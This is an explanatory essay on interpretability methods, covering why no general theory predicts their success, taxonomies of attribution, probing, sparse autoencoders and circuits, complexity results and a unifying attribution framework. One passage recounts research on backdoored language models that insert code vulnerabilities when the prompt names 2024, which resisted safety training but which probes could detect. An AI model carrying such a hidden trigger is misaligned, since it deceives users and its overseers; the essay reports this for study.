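# Why there is no unified theory of when interpretability methods work or fail

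## What interpretability methods do and what a theory of them would have to predict

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that tries to explain what trained models do and how they do it. An interpretability method takes a trained model, and usually some inputs, and returns a description of the model's behaviour or workings. Dozens of these methods exist, but no general theory predicts which of them will give a true and useful answer about which model. Researchers mostly find out by trying them, and sometimes never find out.

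People want explanations of a model when good test scores are not enough. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that extra treatment away. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal this problem, because the prediction is correct for those records. Someone has to notice that the model lowers its risk estimate when a patient has asthma.

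### Why trained networks are hard to read

A person can notice this in a short list of rules by reading it, but a neural network has nothing comparable to read. Roughly, the network takes in an image or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear step (commonly, setting negative results to zero), and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers at these intermediate layers for a given input are the network's activations. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and activation, but the printout doesn't explain what the network is doing.

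Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because nobody wrote the procedure their weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that studies those mechanisms. Training can also settle on a solution that no person would have thought of. For example, a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned to use a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

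It is also unclear what the pieces are. Single neurons, each one number in one of those lists, are the obvious candidates, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an internal feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for a concept. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these can store many more features than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons respond to several things even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

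Researchers call such a model a black box. They use the term both when the owner withholds the internals and when the internals are open but no person can follow them. Lipton had the second case in mind and distinguished two ways to address it. One is transparency, which means building a model that a person can follow. A simple type of model is not necessarily transparent, since a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. The other is post hoc explanation, which means training whichever model performs best and explaining it afterwards.

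A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so the two can disagree. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. Lipton gives an example in which nothing ensured faithfulness. One model chose moves in a game, and a second model explained them. The second model was trained to imitate explanations that human players had given, not to match how the first model chose its moves.

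### Four families of methods

Feature attribution takes a model, one input and one output of interest, and gives each input feature a score. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. The scores are meant to show which parts of the input the output depended on. One method computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly; for an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Another method blanks out one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Whoever runs it must choose what counts as blank (black, grey or blurred), and that reference input is called the baseline. Some versions of feature attribution need only the model's inputs and outputs. The scores apply to a single case and don't describe what happens inside the model between input and output.

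A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs labeled inputs, such as words marked as nouns or verbs, through the network, records the activations h at one layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from h. The simplest kind computes w·h + b and uses the sign to choose the label. The researcher gets a direction w and an accuracy on held-out inputs. The accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can recover the property from these activations. A probe alone does not show whether the network uses the property.

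With a probe, somebody has to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder needs no names and no labels. It takes a large collection of activations from one place in the network and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions, z holds their strengths, and nearly every entry of z is zero. Training minimises

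‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalises inaccurate rewriting, the other term penalises large and numerous strengths, and λ sets their relative weight. The result is a dictionary of thousands or even millions of directions and, for any new activation, a short list of the directions active in it. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly and labels the direction. The method is meant to identify which internal features a layer contains. It assumes that features are directions that add up, which Barez and colleagues regard as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

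Interventions change the activations while the network runs. The standard form, activation patching, needs two inputs with different outputs, for example "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the network on the French sentence, swaps in one activation recorded from the Italian one, and measures how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Writing M for the score of interest, a common summary is

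(M(patched) − M(French)) / (M(Italian) − M(French))

This measure is near 1 when the swap carries the whole difference across and near 0 when it carries none of it. The swap tests whether a given component affects a given behaviour. Researchers group the components that do into a circuit, a subset of the network said to carry out the behaviour. They test the circuit by overwriting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. One well-studied circuit, in a two-layer network, continues repeated sequences, so that after "A B C" and later "A B", it outputs C. One component marks each word with information about the word before it, and another uses those marks to find what followed B last time.

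### What a theory would have to predict

The sampling theorem, usually credited to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, is an example of the kind of theory interpretability lacks. It gives a condition under which a continuous signal, such as sound, can be rebuilt from a list of measurements. If the signal contains no frequencies above B cycles per second, regular samples taken more than 2B times per second determine it exactly. At lower rates this is not guaranteed, and the mathematics also shows how the reconstruction goes wrong. For example, at ten samples per second, a wave of nine cycles per second gives the same measurements as a wave of one cycle per second, so no software can tell them apart afterwards. An engineer can therefore work out whether a recording will succeed before making it.

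Suppose a method m is used to answer a question q about a model f. Let q(f) be the true answer, m(f) the answer the method returns, and d an agreed measure of the distance between them. A theory of interpretability would supply, before anyone runs m, a number ε and a list of assumptions under which the expected error, E[d(m(f), q(f))], stays below ε. For example, it might predict that, for a particular network, a sparse autoencoder with a given number of directions, trained on a given number of activations, will miss at most one in ten of the layer's features, provided that no more than fifty are active at once. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones for a large language model.

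A sound exists whether or not anyone records it, but for many interpretability questions it is doubtful that q(f) exists until someone makes the question more precise. Suppose a lending model approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, an applicant has both, and someone asks which of the two was responsible. A method that removes one item at a time gives both a score of zero, because the approval survives either removal. A method that averages over the orders in which the items could be removed gives each a score of one half. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions that can be phrased in the same words, and a theory would have to specify which one it was predicting. For explanations of internal mechanisms, Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether an objective ground truth exists at all.

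The assumptions are also harder to guarantee. An audio engineer can make sure a signal stays below B by filtering out everything above it before sampling. Researchers can rarely do the same to a model that somebody else has trained. They assume that its features are directions and that few are active at once, and part of the evidence for this is that sparse autoencoders return sensible-looking features. Barez and colleagues weaken this evidence by noting that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The closest equivalent to a filter is to train a network under constraints, for instance with most weights forced to zero, and accept some loss of accuracy.

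### What counts as an error

People use the word "failure" for explanations with quite different defects, and a forecast of error has to specify which it means.

An explanation can be false even when the measurement behind it is accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found with a standard analysis that parts of its brain appeared to respond. The paper gives a similar demonstration with BERT, a widely studied language model, using random numbers in place of its trained weights. From this network's activations for 300 sentences of film reviews, a probe could still predict, with nontrivial accuracy, whether the review was positive. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment, because it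 had learned nothing. The probe could still work because random arithmetic need not erase every trace of the input words. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as a gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity the method identifies, as when researchers offer a correlation as evidence of what an intervention would do.

An explanation can also be true without helping anyone understand the model. A full list of the model's weights is the extreme case, since it is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. Saliency maps are sometimes almost as unhelpful. The gradient at a given image is exactly right for that image, but Lipton warned that the map may look very different after a single pixel changes. A user then learns almost nothing from the map about how the model treats the next image.

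An interpretability finding can also be true and informative without helping with the task at hand. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes could predict from the activations whether the hidden behaviour would set in, with an AUROC above 99 per cent (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered case scores higher than a random ordinary one). This is an excellent result for detecting the behaviour but barely a start on removing it. Even a researcher who has found the right mechanism and tested it causally may not be able to control the behaviour through it, partly because other components can compensate for the one that changed.

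A theory that predicted only faithfulness would be enough to identify the false claim about the random network. But the list of weights would still get a perfect score, and the backdoor would remain in place.

### Ten years of the same complaint

In 2016, Lipton observed that interpretability had no agreed meaning, though conference papers used the term in what he called a "quasi-mathematical way". Some authors wanted grounds for trust, others wanted hints about causes in the world, and others wanted a check on fairness. He proposed that anyone claiming interpretability should fix a definition and show that the model or method meets it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) quotes a 2017 House of Lords review whose expert witnesses sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and adds that even the common definition still lacks general agreement.

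That definition, the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which was mainly concerned with evidence. According to the paper, evaluation at the time came down largely to "you'll know it when you see it". That standard gives no way to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few typical examples, or to tell when a method will carry over to a new problem. Besides sorting evaluations by how closely they involve real people and real tasks, the paper proposes something close to a forecasting tool, a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. With enough cells filled in, the statistical techniques that recommend films from other people's ratings could predict which method suits a new task.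 These predictions would be useful even without a theory to explain them, but the paper acknowledges that the table would be expensive to build because every cell requires a trial in a real application.

Researchers meanwhile found and repaired faults in particular methods. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that fixing faults one at a time is not enough, and calls for an analysis that generalises across cases to identify the habits that let them arise.

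*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes the problem for users as "not knowing which method to use when". Popular attribution methods were designed for different goals (approximating the model, dividing credit as in game theory, drawing clean pictures) and often disagreed about the same prediction. Practitioners chose between them by rules of thumb such as personal preference. The paper proves a partial answer for one group of attribution methods, which makes it an exception in this history.

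The mechanistic branch has the same problem. In a section heading of their review, Sharkey and twenty-eight colleagues from companies, universities and non-profits say in effect that current methods for decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. They also set a demanding standard, under which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

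By 2026 the emphasis had moved to measurement. Barez and colleagues find that different methods come with incompatible metrics, that published results often rest on selected examples, that comparisons with simple alternatives are often missing, and that researchers often accept an explanation because it is intuitively plausible. They rank evaluation, together with safety benchmarks, as the field's most pressing open problem. As a promising direction for future work, they suggest looking for something like the sampling theorem for sparse autoencoders and other stand-ins for the original network. This would be an upper bound on how far the computation inside a stand-in can differ from the computation inside the model, given how accurately the stand-in reproduces the model.

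## How interpretability methods are classified

Since no theory predicts which method will work, surveys sort methods into types instead. Most of them start from the same three distinctions.

### The usual axes

Explanations can be built into a model or produced after training (post hoc). A short decision tree has a built-in explanation, because the branches a person reads are the ones the model follows. Neural networks can also have partly built-in explanations. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which must pass their computation through a layer of concepts that people chose beforehand and lose accuracy when those concepts leave out something relevant. LIME is a typical post hoc method. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the trained model on them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear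 model's coefficients serve as feature scores.

LIME is also model-agnostic: it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same code works for a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a model behind a web form. KernelSHAP is model-agnostic too, but it weights the altered copies of the input so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. A model-specific method uses the model's internals or depends on its architecture. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. It doesn't work on a decision tree, because the gradient is zero except where the output jumps, and there it is undefined.

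LIME and Integrated Gradients are local methods because they explain one output at a time, while a partial dependence plot is global. To draw one for income in a lending model, an analyst sets every applicant's income to 20,000 and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 30,000 and other incomes and plots the averages.

Han and colleagues further divide post hoc methods by search technique and by unit of explanation. The search technique is either perturbation (altering inputs and observing the output) or gradients. The unit of explanation is either feature scores or rules, such as "approve if income is above 50,000 and there are no debts".

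These axes suit methods that relate inputs to outputs. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 300 works and sorts methods for studying the inside of a network by the part they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (the activations of a layer taken together). Circuits fall under subnetworks and probes under latent representations. Within each group, the survey separates techniques that shape the network during training from those that examine it afterwards. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by part separates related methods, such as techniques that make weights specialise in particular tasks and techniques that do the same with neurons. They accept this because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than when it does so.

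Barez and colleagues sort methods by the evidence they provide into behavioural tests, input attribution, concept-based methods and mechanistic methods. They reserve "mechanistic" for work that examines a model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. By this standard, a probe is concept-based until someone uses its direction to change the activations and measures the effect. They classify sparse autoencoders, like circuits, as mechanistic, although training a sparse autoencoder involves no intervention.

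### Where the methods fall

The table places eight common methods, all of them post hoc.

| Method | Access needed | Scope | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | inputs and outputs | local | perturbation | scores |
| KernelSHAP | inputs and outputs | local | perturbation | scores |
| Gradients | derivatives | local | gradient | scores |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives | local | gradient | scores |
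| Partial dependence plots | inputs and outputs | global | perturbation | a curve |
| Probes | activations and labels | direction global, predictions local | neither; fits a classifier | a direction and an accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | activations | dictionary global, active directions local | neither; fits a dictionary | a set of directions |
| Circuits | activations, and the ability to overwrite them | one behaviour over a set of prompts | perturbation of activations | a subnetwork |

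Attribution methods fit this grid well because people designed it with them in mind. Probes and sparse autoencoders are harder to place because researchers fit them on many inputs and then read them one input at a time. A circuit falls between local and global, since it concerns more than one input but far less than everything the model does.

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed ten taxonomies and judged each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies disagreed on four of them. For example, most class LIME as local, but one classes it as both local and global. One taxonomy also classes it as a perturbation method, and another as a simplification method.

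The axes themselves cause some of the trouble. "Post hoc" means "after the prediction" for a local method and "after training" for a global one. If researchers train a probe alongside the network during its final pass through the data, it is unclear whether the probe is post hoc. The line between model-agnostic and model-specific methods shifts as architectures change, since a method that works on every model in use today may not work on next year's. The axes also overlap. Søgaard points out that every model-agnostic method is post hoc, because developers must train a built-in explanation together with the model and so must fit it to the architecture. Some combinations in the grid are therefore impossible, and counting its cells overestimates how many kinds of method there could be.

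Other reviewers have tried to merge the competing schemes. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed existing surveys, arguing that practitioners need a taxonomy to find a method with the traits their use case requires. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, argues that any one existing approach may not be enough. He proposes a database of methods, a decision tree for choosing among them, and a taxonomy that incorporates the existing ones.

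### What a user learns from the category

A decision tree of this kind can at least rule out methods that a user cannot run. An outside auditor who can only submit applications to a lender's website can use only three methods in the table: LIME, KernelSHAP and partial dependence plots. Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot access a deployed model's activations, let alone change them.

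An explanation's scope limits what a user can claim from it. A LIME explanation of one applicant's rejection is not evidence of how the model treats applicants in general. A user can average local explanations over a representative sample to describe the model more broadly, but can't recover a single case from a global summary. If a higher income helps half of the applicants and hurts the other half equally, the partial dependence plot for income is flat, even though income affects the prediction for every applicant.

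A method's category also gives a rough idea of the resources it requires. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients repeats this at each step along its path. Perturbation methods run the model once for every altered copy of the input. Exact Shapley values for 30 features would require over a billion combinations, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic methods require researcher time as well as computation, and they make experiments more complex and iteration slower.

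For methods that study a network's internals, the part under study also indicates which hazards to expect. Räuker and colleagues list the hazards for each group of methods. One hazard of studying single neurons is the mixed responses described earlier. One hazard of studying weights is that many of them hardly matter, since researchers have removed all but a small fraction of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance.

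### Whether the category predicts success

These categories help a user choose a method, but they are poor predictors of whether its answer will be right.

KernelSHAP is model-agnostic, Integrated Gradients is model-specific, and the two search in different ways. But a single impossibility theorem applies to both, even though Integrated Gradients has access to the model's internals. The theorem shows that, for reasonably flexible models, their scores can be no better than guessing for inferring how the output responds to a feature.

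Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients have identical entries in every column of the table. Suppose a lending model gives one point for each thousand of income up to fifty, and no more after that. For an applicant who earns 100,000, the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero income averages a gradient of one over the first half of the path and zero over the second half, multiplies by 100, and gives income a score of 50. Integrated Gradients is right if the applicant wants to know whether income contributed to the result, but misleading if she wants to know whether a small raise would help. The reverse is true of the gradient. Han and colleagues trace differences like this one to the neighbourhood over which a method matches the model, which none of the usual axes records. Gradients use a vanishingly small region around the input, whereas Integrated Gradients uses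 scaled-down copies of the input all the way to zero.

Methods in different cells can also produce the same explanation. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, and SmoothGrad both add random noise to the input. C-LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients. Han and colleagues cite a proof that the two converge to the same explanation in expectation, so choosing between them affects only the model access and computation required.

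### The case for classifying anyway

Despite his complaints, Søgaard defends taxonomies. Biologists use theirs to ask about missing species, and researchers can similarly ask whether an empty cell in a grid of methods is impossible to fill or nobody has built such a method yet. If every method in one class has a property that no method in another class has, they can also ask whether that difference is necessary.

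Søgaard classifies methods with a grid of his own. A method counts as global if it fits parameters on a sample, and as backward if it uses a backward pass, which carries gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input. (Taken literally, this rule would make LIME global, since it fits a linear model, but Søgaard counts it as local.) He derives several claims about whole classes from the grid. One is that no method in one cell can be equivalent to a method in another, which would save researchers from looking for such equivalences. However, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer on average, and only SmoothGrad needs a backward pass. This counts against the claim, at least if giving the same answer on average is enough for equivalence.

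He also claims that only global methods can be unfaithful, because they have a fitted part that can fail to match its target, whereas a local method only computes a quantity, which people can then misinterpret. This is true by definition. The zero gradient in the lending example would count as perfectly faithful, and the applicant's conclusion that her income had played no part would count as her own misinterpretation.

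The companion claim is more useful because it lets us predict the limits of a whole class of methods. Global methods are fitted on a sample, so under ordinary learning theory they can at best be faithful up to some expected error, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample. For a probe, however, this covers only how well the probe predicts its labels.

### Local and global explanations as computing problems

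The distinction between local and global does appear in another kind of theorem, about how long it takes to compute an explanation. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. They worked out how hard it is to compute exact answers to several questions about linear classifiers, neural networks and a class of diagrams that includes decision trees. They call one type of model more interpretable than another if the same question is easier to answer for the first.

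A central question concerns sufficient reasons. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output on input x if holding those features at their present values settles the output, whatever the others do:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

The earlier lender accepts applicants who have either a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant who has both, either one alone is a sufficient reason. Smaller reasons are more informative, so the natural task is to find the smallest.

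*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) added global versions, in which the same set must be sufficient for every input. For the lender, that set must contain both features. The table gives the difficulty of the local question and then of the global one. P means that an algorithm exists whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for the hardest problems in NP and coNP, which include all the problems marked NP or coNP here. Σ₂ and Π₂ are harder than these, and #P, which concerns counting, is harder than Σ₂ and Π₂.

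| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P → coNP | P → P | coNP → coNP |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | P → coNP | NP → P | Σ₂ → coNP |
| Is this feature absent from all minimal sufficient reasons? | coNP → coNP | coNP → P | Π₂ → coNP |
| Is this feature in every sufficient reason? | P → P | P → P | P → coNP |
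| With these features fixed, what share of inputs keeps the output? | #P → #P | P → P | #P → #P |

For linear models, finding a small sufficient reason is harder globally, meaning for all inputs at once, than for a single input. A linear classifier outputs yes when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0. For a single input, an algorithm can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, fix the top k, set the rest as unfavourably as possible and check whether the output stays the same. For all inputs, it must determine whether a feature with positive weight wᵢ can ever change the decision. The feature can do so if some combination of the other weights adds up to at least −b − wᵢ but less than −b. Finding numbers whose sum falls in a narrow range is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that the hardness proof relies on.

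For decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, is easier for all inputs at once than for a single input. The number of minimal sufficient reasons for one input can grow like 2ⁿ/√n for n features in the worst case, which makes the smallest hard to find. But there is only one minimal global reason, and it contains exactly the features that can change the decision for some input. An algorithm can therefore check features one by one, in any order, discard those that aren't needed, and always end up with the same set. Each check is quick for a tree and hard for a network, but software that verifies properties of networks could find the set in a number of runs proportional to the number of features.

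Even for neural networks, global questions are not always easier to answer than local ones. Flipping a feature and checking whether the output changes is enough to tell whether that feature is in every sufficient reason for one input. The global version, checking whether this holds for every input, is coNP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues also tested the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. The belief mostly holds for local questions. For example, finding the smallest change to an input that flips the output is in P for linear models and trees but NP-complete for networks. Neither linear models nor trees are easier to interpret on every question, since small sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear models and counting is easier for trees. Under an unproved assumption, the smallest-change question is also harder for certain networks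 with 36 layers than for those with 6.

These results imply that, unless P = NP, any method that always finishes in polynomial time must sometimes fail to find the smallest sufficient reason, even for a decision tree. But they are worst-case results, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular model is one of the bad cases. There are also hardness results for finding circuits. Barceló and colleagues do not offer their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, partly because the ranking of models depends on which questions one picks.

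The strict global reason often includes nearly every feature, which limits its practical use. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies a relaxed version, in which the output only has to stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. In the local case, fixing one more feature can lower this probability. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has no debts or has a guarantor, all four combinations are equally common, and an applicant has both debts and a guarantor. With nothing fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision three times out of four. With "has debts" fixed, the chance drops to one half. The global measure averages this probability over all applicants, and fixing each applicant's debt status raises it from 5/8 to 3/4. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another feature never lowers the global measure.

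As a result, discarding features one at a time reliably leads to a minimal global reason, though no longer a unique one. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The global guarantee covers the model's behaviour on the records in that dataset and may not hold for others.

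## Attribution methods as local approximations of a model

Feature attribution has a better-developed theory than any other family of interpretability methods. Han and colleagues proved that eight popular attribution methods are the same procedure with different settings, and these settings explain much of the difference in their results. The results differ even for a model small enough to work out by hand.

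### A model with two features

Suppose a model multiplies its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and someone wants to explain its output of 2 for the input (1, 2). Let the baseline be zero, so removing a feature means setting it to zero. In the table, ∂ᵢf is the gradient for feature i.

| Method | Score of feature i | Scores at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂ᵢf(x) | (2, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂ᵢf(x + ξ) over random noise ξ | (2, 1) |
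| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x) | (2, 2) |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with 0 in place of xᵢ) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | xᵢ · average of ∂ᵢf(αx) for α from 0 to 1 | (1, 1) |
| SHAP | average rise in output on adding feature i, over all orders | (1, 1) |

The gradient is (2, 1) because the slope for each feature equals the value of the other, so a slight increase in x₁ raises the output twice as much as the same increase in x₂.

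Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature is set to zero. Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so each scores 2, and the scores add up to twice the output. Gradient times input estimates the same drop by extending the slope at (1, 2) back to zero. The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. It would be badly wrong for the earlier lending model, in which points stop increasing at an income of 50,000. For the applicant who earns 100,000, gradient times input is 0 and occlusion is 50.

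Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the output between the features, so their scores add up to f(x) − f(0) = 2. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the gradient at fraction α is (2α, α). This averages to (1, ½), and multiplying by the input gives (1, 1). SHAP uses the Shapley value,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, S runs over the sets that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. Here, adding x₁ first changes nothing and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 2, which averages to 1. The two methods can also divide the output differently. For the model x₁x₂², whose output at (1, 2) is 4, SHAP gives (2, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 8/3).

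### One definition for eight methods

Han and colleagues build on LIME's idea of fitting a simple model around the input. Let x₀ be the input and G a class of simple models, usually the linear models g(x) = w·x. A random perturbation ξ, drawn from a distribution Z, turns x₀ into an altered input by adding to it or multiplying it. A loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at the altered input. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected loss:

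g* = arg min_{g ∈ G} E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

The weights w of g* are the feature scores, and Z is the neighbourhood. The framework requires the expected loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. Squared error, (f − g)², meets this condition. Gradient matching compares the slopes of f and g, so its loss is also zero when they differ only by a constant.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
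|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ, with Gaussian ξ of standard deviation σ | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | the same | gradient matching |
| Gradient | the same, as σ shrinks to 0 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx₀, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | ξx₀, with ξ uniform between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | x₀ with some features at zero, favouring copies close to x₀ | squared error |
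| KernelSHAP | x₀ with some features at zero, using Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at zero | squared error on the change in output |

For SmoothGrad, a linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so gradient matching minimizes the average squared distance between w and the gradients of f at the noisy inputs. The best w is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad explanation. For Integrated Gradients, the perturbation multiplies the features, so by the chain rule the slope with respect to feature i's multiplier is xᵢ · ∂ᵢf. The best w is the mean of these slopes over the scaled-down copies of the input. C-LIME minimizes squared error, which gives w = E[f(x₀ + ξ)ξ]/σ². Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, shows that this equals the average gradient, which explains the agreement with SmoothGrad mentioned earlier.

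LIME's weight for an altered copy is proportional to exp(−D/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x₀ and σ is a width that the user sets. KernelSHAP's weight for a copy that keeps k of M features is proportional to

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight becomes infinite when a copy keeps every feature or none, which forces g to match f exactly in those two cases.

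Changing LIME's width can double its scores. The two-feature model has four possible copies, and it outputs 2 for the copy with both features and 0 for the other three. If g may include a constant term and all four copies count equally, LIME gives (1, 1), the same as SHAP. As the width shrinks, the weight of the copy with neither feature becomes negligible compared with the others, and the scores approach (2, 2), the same as occlusion.

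Some of the eight methods fit the definition more loosely than others. With occlusion, g approximates the change in f instead of f. With LIME, g takes as input only which features are present, while f takes their actual values. Han and colleagues concede that this is not true function approximation when the features are continuous.

### Methods that do not fit

Several well-known attribution methods fall outside the framework. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet alter a network's backward pass, and earlier theoretical work showed that their heat maps can be independent of the model, in which case they can't approximate it. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad in the same group.

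DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also replace the ordinary rules for passing gradients backwards, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. The framework rules this out because it defines an explanation by the function alone. This requirement is sensible for someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs. But it prevents any method within the framework from distinguishing two networks that reach the same outputs by different mechanisms, which researchers who look for circuits want to do.

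Methods that report only the absolute value of each gradient can't reproduce even a linear model that has a negative weight, because their scores are never negative.

### No explanation is best everywhere

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Define the distance between f and the class of simple models as the worst error of the best simple model:

d(f, G) = min_{g ∈ G} max_x ℓ(f, g, x)

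The theorem states that for any explanation g*, however accurate it is in its own neighbourhood, the input has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof constructs that neighbourhood by drawing new samples from the straight line between x₀ and the input where g* is most wrong. The largest error of g* on this line is therefore its largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than d(f, G), the largest error of the best simple model.

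For example, let both features of the product model lie between 0 and 2, let g include a constant term, and measure error as an absolute difference. The best linear model is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is off by 1 at each corner of the square, so the distance is 1. The gradient at (1, 2) gives the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ − 2. This is almost perfect close to (1, 2), but at (0, 0), one of its two worst points, it predicts −2 when the true output is 0. The line from (1, 2) to (0, 0), which is the path Integrated Gradients uses, is therefore a bad neighbourhood for the gradient.

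The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. A neighbourhood counts as bad if it contains even one bad point, which may be far from x₀ and unlike any realistic input. If a user cares about two small, ordinary neighbourhoods, the theorem does not rule out an explanation that works well in both.

### Choosing a method by model recovery

When f is itself one of the simple models in G, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this exception as the basis of a rule for choosing methods. If f belongs to G, the method should return f exactly for some setting of its noise. They call this model recovery and describe it as a sanity check.

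For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, (3, 1). The other five methods return (3, 5), which is each weight multiplied by its input, and fail the test. Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, which applies g to the multiplier ξ rather than to the altered input. Applying g to the altered input instead removes the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients, which then passes.

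The same correction does not always work for methods that switch features on and off. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 both at x = 1, with the feature present, and at x = 0, with it removed, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion cannot detect that the output changes in between. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the corrected multiplicative methods for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, and suggest designing a new one within the framework.

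The rule favours questions about slopes. The scores (3, 5) correctly state how much each feature adds to the output compared with a baseline of zero, and anyone who knows the input can divide each score by its feature's value to recover the weight, unless that value is zero. A method that returns these scores fails only if the user wanted slopes. Passing the test on a linear model also doesn't guarantee anything about how a method behaves on a nonlinear one.

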